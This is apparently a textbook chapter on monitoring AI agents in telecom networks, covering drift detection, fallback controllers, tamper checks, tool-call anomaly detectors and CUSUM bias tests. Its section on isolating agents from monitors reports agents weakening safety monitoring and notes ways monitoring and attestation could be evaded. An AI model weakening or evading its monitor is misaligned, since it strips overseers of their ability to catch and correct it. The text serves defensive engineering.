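The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has special rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An agent whose failure could cut off emergency calls may meet this definition. One that only picks video quality normally would not. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so many agents that respond to intrusions are probably excluded too.

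The high-risk duties for these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them by 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The amendment did not change the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI have applied since August 2026, but they affect customer chatbots more than agents that configure routers.

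Under the 2024 text of the Act, a high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its lifetime, so that others can identify risky situations and monitor how it works. Its provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. The people overseeing the system must be able to override or stop it, and they must be made aware of automation bias. A network operator may want to keep logs for longer than six months because engineers investigating a fault that appears only in the Christmas peak, for example, will need the logs from the previous December.

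## Monitoring a live agent and acting on alarms

A canary release shows how an agent behaves for a few weeks in part of the network. Later, traffic changes, suppliers update their equipment and attackers try new methods. These changes, called drift, gradually make earlier test results outdated. An operator therefore needs a monitor, a separate program that checks the live agent and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

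A monitor can watch the agent's inputs, its confidence, its actions and the results for users.

| What to watch | Faults it reveals first | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of traffic, broken sensors, crudely falsified measurements | Bad decisions on familiar inputs |
| Confidence | Situations in which training left the right choice unclear | Mistakes that the agent makes with confidence |
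| Actions | Loops, broken limits, a sudden preference for one action | Ordinary-looking actions that are wrong for the situation |
| Results for users | Slow bias, and harm from causes nobody expected | Harm that hasn't happened yet, and users who have given up |

Suppose a software update makes rural cells report only half of the data waiting in their queues. A check on the inputs would catch negative queue lengths in the first report, but it misses this fault because the values are still within the usual range. The agent's confidence is also high, because the reports resemble those from thousands of quiet cells it has already processed. It therefore gives the rural cells fewer resource blocks. A check on the agent's actions may reveal this within hours if it compares groups of cells. Test phones in those cells also record the longer delays, but by then customers have experienced them too.

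Many networks also have a safety program that can change the agent's actions before they take effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action. The executed actions can look normal even as the agent gets worse and the safety program corrects more and more of its proposals.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the inputs used in the agent's training and testing. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three ways to detect when the video controller Pensieve was operating on such inputs. On detecting them, each method switches to a simple fallback controller, which picks the video quality from the amount of video already in the player's buffer.

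- Novelty detection looks only at the inputs. A standard statistical method, the one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the training data. The detector receives the average and spread of recent download speeds, and three results in a row outside the boundary trigger the switch.
- Agent disagreement uses five copies of the controller, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and compares the probabilities they give to each action.
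- Value disagreement uses a single controller and five neural networks that each predict its future reward. If their predictions differ widely, nobody can be sure how well the controller will do.

For agent disagreement, the program first discards the two copies furthest from the average. For each of the other three, it calculates the distance between the copy's probabilities *p* and the average probabilities *q*,

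distance = the sum of *p*(*a*) × ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) over all actions *a*,

and adds up the three distances. With only two qualities to choose from, the total is 0 if all three copies give the higher quality a probability of 90%. If two say 90% and the third says 20%, the total is about 0.76. The switch depends on how much this total varies over the last five steps, so copies that disagree strongly but steadily may not trigger it.

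A more sensitive alarm will always look safer in unfamiliar conditions. Rotman and colleagues therefore set the thresholds so that all three methods performed equally well when conditions matched the training data. They used six datasets, two recorded from mobile networks and four artificial. Training on each dataset and testing on all six gave six matching pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

In the matching pairs, Pensieve alone did best, followed by the protected versions and then the fallback, so the protection reduced performance. In the mismatched pairs, Pensieve usually did worse than the fallback and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three methods improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case. Value disagreement achieved the highest single results because it sometimes let Pensieve continue in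 unfamiliar conditions that it could handle.

Agent disagreement did much worse, and its average result was still below that of random choice. The researchers suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies. They would then disagree even in familiar conditions, and a threshold high enough to ignore this disagreement would also miss disagreement that matters. Novelty detection was also by far the fastest method to train. Its detector took less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of the controller.

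These are preliminary results for one controller and one fallback, and none of the three methods reliably reveals a bias. If the reward leaves out users at the edge of the cell, all five copies will probably serve those users poorly, and their outputs will agree. Novelty detection could also create unequal treatment. If rural traffic makes up only 1% of the training data, a boundary drawn around most of the data may exclude it, and rural users will get the fallback controller nearly all the time.

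### Rules for known dangers

A newer approach corrects the controller only in conditions where it is known to fail. ReGuard, the tool in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searches for realistic conditions under which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several conventional ones. It then compares their decisions step by step and turns the differences into simple rules.

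One of the controllers ReGuard protects, Park, assigns computing jobs to servers. Under the worst conditions ReGuard found, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle in 98% of decisions. In normal conditions, that slow server received only 5.6% of the jobs. When a small job arrives while the slow server has a backlog and a particular fast server has room, one of the resulting rules limits Park's choice to suitable servers. For a controller that sets sending rates, the rules slightly lower or raise the rate. When no rule applies, ReGuard leaves the controller's decision unchanged.

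The first set of rules closed 85% of the performance gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage (which controls sending rates) and 79% for Park. The rules also slightly improved performance on normal traffic, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult conditions often made it worse. Sage has 10 milliseconds to make each decision. It used 41% of that time without the rules and at most about 50% with them.

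The researchers then searched for new failures in the protected controllers and wrote new rules, three times in all. Sage's average gap in the worst conditions they could find fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. This is stronger evidence than a test on the original failures, because each new search could have exposed a weakness that the rules had missed or created.

The rules still cover only the dangers the search can find. The researchers left fairness between connections to future work, so a rule that makes Sage send faster might take capacity from other users of the same link. An operator should measure how such rules affect those users before using them.

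### Handing control to a simpler controller

Most designs for switching between controllers follow the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides into three parts: an advanced controller that is designed for the best performance but has no guarantees; a simple controller that keeps the system stable and safe, perhaps with worse performance; and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers can focus their proofs on the simple controller and the decision module, even when the advanced controller is a complex neural network. In an aviation example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

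The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose a queue has room for 100 packets and grows by at most 10 packets per step, and the fallback needs three steps to stop the growth. If the agent keeps control now, the next chance to switch comes one step later. The agent may therefore keep control only if

queue now + 10 + 30 ≤ 100,

which means that the module must switch as soon as the queue exceeds 60 packets. If the check itself can take up to a full step, the limit falls to 50.

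Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, prove a general version of this rule. A monitor that takes a reading every ε seconds, and needs almost that long to check it, must look 2ε + *h* seconds ahead, where *h* is the warning time that the safety response needs. The proof requires a reliable limit on how far conditions can change in those 2ε + *h* seconds. On a network, a cut cable can change conditions faster than anything in the past data. They tested their monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, not on a network.

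Operators should test the fallback for bias too. If the fallback is an old scheduler that serves the strongest signals first, every alarm will bring back its bias against people with weak signals. An attacker who learns how to trigger the alarm can also force the switch at will, so operators should choose a fallback they could accept running for a whole day.

It is less clear when the agent should get control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch, and they found little earlier work on switching back. Their design retrains the neural controller after it proposes something unsafe, and can then return control to it. With a permanent switch, a single false alarm would take the agent out of service until an engineer intervened. An automatic return avoids this but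 can lead to constant switching.

### Switching too often

If an alarm score hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth between the two controllers every few seconds. Each switch may move phones between cells or send traffic along a different path, and each controller has to start from the state the other left. Users may get worse service than either controller would have given alone.

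One remedy is to blend the two controllers' outputs and change the mixture gradually, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes. But blended designs are hard to certify, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They also don't suit either-or decisions, such as whether a cell is on or off.

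A more common remedy uses two thresholds and a waiting period. For example, the fallback might take over when the alarm score rises above 0.8 and hand control back to the agent only after the score has stayed below 0.5 for ten minutes. With a single threshold for both directions, small measurement errors can cause repeated switching, as *Eureka* (2026) explains for a system that switches between two ways of running AI agents.

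Waiting before acting can do little harm to performance. *Risk-Aware and Stable Edge Server Selection Under Network Latency SLOs* (2026) tested different waiting periods for a program that chooses which nearby server should handle a user's requests. Lengthening the period from two steps to six cut the switching rate from 11% to 2%, while the average delay rose only from 0.422 to 0.426 seconds. With a period of eight steps, the program never switched and the average delay was 0.414 seconds. Most of the switches had therefore achieved nothing, at least on this one recording. *EnvelopeTC* (2026) tested a traffic controller that has to wait before it can reroute the same traffic again. Removing the wait improved neither link use nor transfer times.

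A recording with a sudden server failure would probably have shown more harm from waiting. The waiting period should therefore apply mainly to the agent's return, and the switch to the fallback should be immediate when the danger is serious.

### Falsified measurements and altered applications

If an attacker falsifies the measurements, the agent and its monitor may both rely on the same false data. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) built three checks into the controller that hosts xApps. One scans incoming messages for 100 known attack patterns, another looks for falsified measurements, and the third checks that nobody has altered an xApp's program.

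The detector of falsified measurements is a neural network that reads ten consecutive records at a time. Each record gives one phone's speed, resource blocks and packet counts in both directions. The test used three emulated base stations and 50 emulated phones, with some phones' records altered so that the averages and variations were 1.2 to 1.5 times as large. The detector caught 98.0% to 99.4% of the false records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones.

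The message scan and the detector together delayed the data by less than 8 milliseconds with 50 phones and less than 80 milliseconds with 500. The longer delay matters little for an xApp that acts once a second, but it could take up most of a 100-millisecond deadline. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose letting the most urgent xApps read the unchecked data directly, which leaves those xApps unprotected.

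The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. The training data contained the same kind of falsification as the test data, and the emulator left out fading and interference, which make genuine measurements look strange. The researchers acknowledge that slow, subtle falsification may escape the detector. A cell that has exaggerated its service since it was installed may also escape, because its reports never change suddenly.

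To check an xApp's program, the controller sends it a random number. The xApp combines this number with the program in its memory and calculates a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the program changes. The controller does the same calculation with a trusted copy and compares the results. The random number prevents the xApp from repeating an old answer. A check takes about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte, or roughly 6 milliseconds for an 8.5-megabyte xApp. The researchers ran one every five seconds, and the checks detected every piece of code they injected.

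However, the part of the program that answers the controller is inside the xApp, so an attacker who controls the xApp could keep a clean copy of the program for answering checks and run something else. The operator should also make sure the check covers the neural network's weights, because an attacker could change those and leave the rest of the program alone. An unaltered xApp can still be biased, since the check compares it only with the version the operator approved.

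### Unusual sequences of tool calls

For a language-model agent, the most useful record is often the list of tools it called, with each call's inputs and results. *TraceAegis* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of abnormal sequence. In one, the calls come in the wrong order, as when an agent installs a configuration before running the verifier. In the other, the calls come in a normal order but their contents are inconsistent, as when an agent diagnoses a fault on one router and then edits another.

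*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained detectors to tell attacked sessions from normal ones. The main dataset contained 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions for 80 office-type tasks, such as managing files and searching databases. The attacks altered a tool's inputs, its results or both. The detectors received the tool calls and results but not the model's reasoning.

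Zavrak measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the results for one type of neural network.

| What the detector could use | Same tasks in training and test | Different tasks in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the inputs | 0.898 | 0.640 |
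| The text of the inputs and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector tested on the tasks it had trained on looked far better than it was, because it could recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. On different tasks, the order and names of the calls revealed little, so the detector needed to use their contents. The best method, which was also one of the simplest, averaged numerical summaries of the text, gave them to a group of decision trees and scored 0.975.

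A detector could also gain accuracy on these data by recognising one language model's style, because the attacked sessions all came from a single model while the normal ones came from eight. The tasks had nothing to do with networks. An operator would have to collect normal and attacked sessions from its own agent and hold whole types of task out of the training data.

Zavrak's detector works only after a session has ended, so it helps an investigation but doesn't prevent the damage. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking the sequence of steps while the agent works, stopping the agent before its next step if one has gone wrong, and returning it to that step. False alarms do more harm with this approach because each one interrupts a repair.

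### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if harmful decisions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9 or 10 correct ones.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 a day.
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 a day.

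Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is then true. For half of all alarms to be true, the monitor can raise only 9.5 false alarms a day, so the false-alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 10,500 (9.5/99,990). Catching every harmful decision would hardly help, because it would add only half a true alarm a day.

Even the false-alarm rates reported by Alimohammadi and colleagues could produce many false alarms a day. If 500 phones each send one record a second, the network receives 43 million records a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means more than 4,000 false alarms. If the system only drops the suspicious record, each false alarm does little harm. Blocking the base station each time would do more damage than most attackers do. In the researchers' example policy, the system drops every suspicious record, reports moderate and large deviations to the network's managers, and blocks the source only for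 large ones.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. If two detectors with the rates above made their errors independently, and the system raised an alarm only when both agreed, there would be about 10 false alarms a day and 9 true ones. In practice, both may react to the same harmless but unusual event, such as a football crowd. This is less likely if they use different evidence, for example the agent's commands and measurements from test phones.

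Another remedy is to wait for more data. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of recent data blocks that arrive damaged to detect jamming, in which an attacker drowns out a radio signal. Averaging over more blocks makes false alarms less likely but short attacks harder to catch.

They also advise setting the threshold separately for each base station, because schedulers differ in how many damaged blocks they normally allow. The same advice applies to groups of users. If an operator sets one threshold using city cells, rural cells with weaker signals may trigger it constantly, and engineers may learn to ignore rural alarms. The operator should therefore record the false-alarm rate for each group.

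### Detecting slow bias

Slow bias may never produce a single alarming measurement. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, finds it by adding up small deviations. For an agent that divides radio capacity, the operator could use test phones to measure the share of downloads that reach the promised speed, and subtract the rural share from the urban share each day. If this gap normally averages *m* and has a standard deviation of σ, then

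*z*(*t*) = (gap on day *t* − *m*) / σ

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*).

The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the maximum resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the usual rule of setting *k* to half the shift the operator wants to detect, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A common threshold is *h* = 5.

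In this invented example, the normal gap is 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new version of the agent starts running on day 1.

| Day | Gap in points | *z* | Sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

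The sum passes 5 on day 8, although no single day comes close to the 5-point gap needed to trigger a conventional alarm set at three standard deviations.

JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of observations before each type of alarm.

| Shift in standard deviations | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | Alarm at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
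| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the conventional alarm, and it raises fewer false alarms. The conventional alarm is slightly faster for very large shifts, so an operator can run both. These figures are for a CUSUM test that keeps two sums, one for a widening gap and one for a narrowing gap. The test raises a false alarm about once every 465 observations on average, or about every 15 months with daily measurements. But an operator that monitors 100 separate pairs of groups should expect a false alarm about every five days.

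These figures assume that observations are independent, which is rarely true of network data. A storm that worsens rural service today often worsens it tomorrow too. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5 and fades steadily over longer intervals, the sum of many days varies about 1.7 times as much as it would with independent days. False alarms then come much more often than once every 465 observations. Measuring every minute instead of every day usually makes the correlation worse. The operator should first subtract regular patterns, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends, then run the test on long stretches of past data without known faults and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

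CUSUM detects only a change from the normal gap. If the agent has underserved rural cells from the start, that bias is part of the average *m* and will never raise an alarm, so the operator also needs a fixed limit on the gap. An alarm also doesn't show that the agent caused the change. If the gap has widened equally in areas that still use the old controller, the cause is probably something else, such as a fault in rural equipment.

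Some controllers respond to drift by relearning. When EnvelopeTC detects a change in traffic, it tries new settings and chooses among them within 200 to 350 milliseconds. This restores performance quickly but leaves the operator running an agent that nobody has tested in its new form. An attacker could also cause the drift to influence what the agent learns. A cautious operator would let the agent relearn only within fixed limits and test the result before widening them.

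### Keeping the agent away from its monitor

A monitor is useful only if the agent can't change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. A network agent that can edit configurations might do this by accident, for example by deleting an unfamiliar rule that copies logs to the monitor.

The monitor should run under a separate account from the agent, preferably on separate machines. The agent should not have permission to change the monitor's thresholds, the stored logs or the fallback controller, and a second person should approve any change an engineer makes to them. The monitor should also raise an alarm when logs stop arriving. For example, if logs normally arrive every second, it should alert the operator after ten seconds without any.

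A learned controller's actions can remove evidence of poor service, even though it can't edit files. When an energy-saving agent switches off a cell, that cell stops reporting poor service. If the monitor leaves missing measurements out of the average, switching off the worst cells will seem to improve the network. Test phones that stay in the area avoid this problem, because a phone with no signal still records a failure.

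### After an alarm

The operator should decide how to respond before the first alarm, because there may be only seconds to act. The order below suits most agents.

1. Hold. The agent makes no new changes, and the present settings stay in place. This is usually safe for router configurations. An agent that has to keep reacting can continue within narrow limits for a short time. In EnvelopeTC, when the central controller fails, the local agents keep adjusting queues within the last valid limits but stop starting new reroutes after 500 milliseconds.
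2. Fall back. If conditions change too fast for the settings to stay as they are, the fallback controller takes over. For a controller of sending rates, this has to happen almost at once.
3. Undo. Engineers or a program reverse the suspect actions, starting with the most recent, and first check that no later change depends on them. Belter and Głąbowski note that existing methods for handling conflicts in Open RAN may restore an earlier configuration only after performance has fallen. Users have then already felt the effects, so a serious alarm should start this step without waiting for more evidence of harm.
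4. Preserve the record. The operator locks a copy of the inputs exactly as the agent received them, the proposed and executed actions, the alarm scores, and the versions of the agent, its tools and the monitor. The logs have to reach protected storage continuously, because holding, falling back and undoing all change the network, and restarting the agent may erase its memory.
5. Replay and retest. Engineers give the recorded inputs to the same version of the agent in an emulated network. If the fault appears again, they reduce the case to its cause and keep it as a regression test. A language-model agent may need dozens of runs before the fault returns. The repaired agent then goes through the earlier tests and the staged release again.

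If the alarm was false, engineers may want to raise the threshold. Before doing so, they should test the new threshold on records of past true alarms to see how many it would have missed and how much later it would have triggered the rest.

If the alarm was true, the operator also has to find out whom the fault harmed before anyone noticed. With CUSUM, the last time the sum was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the problem began. In the example above, that was just before day 1, so rural customers probably had worse service for all eight days. The operator can check their service records for that period and correct any bills for speeds it did not deliver. It should also keep those eight days out of the retraining data, or the next version of the agent may learn to treat the reduced service as normal demand.
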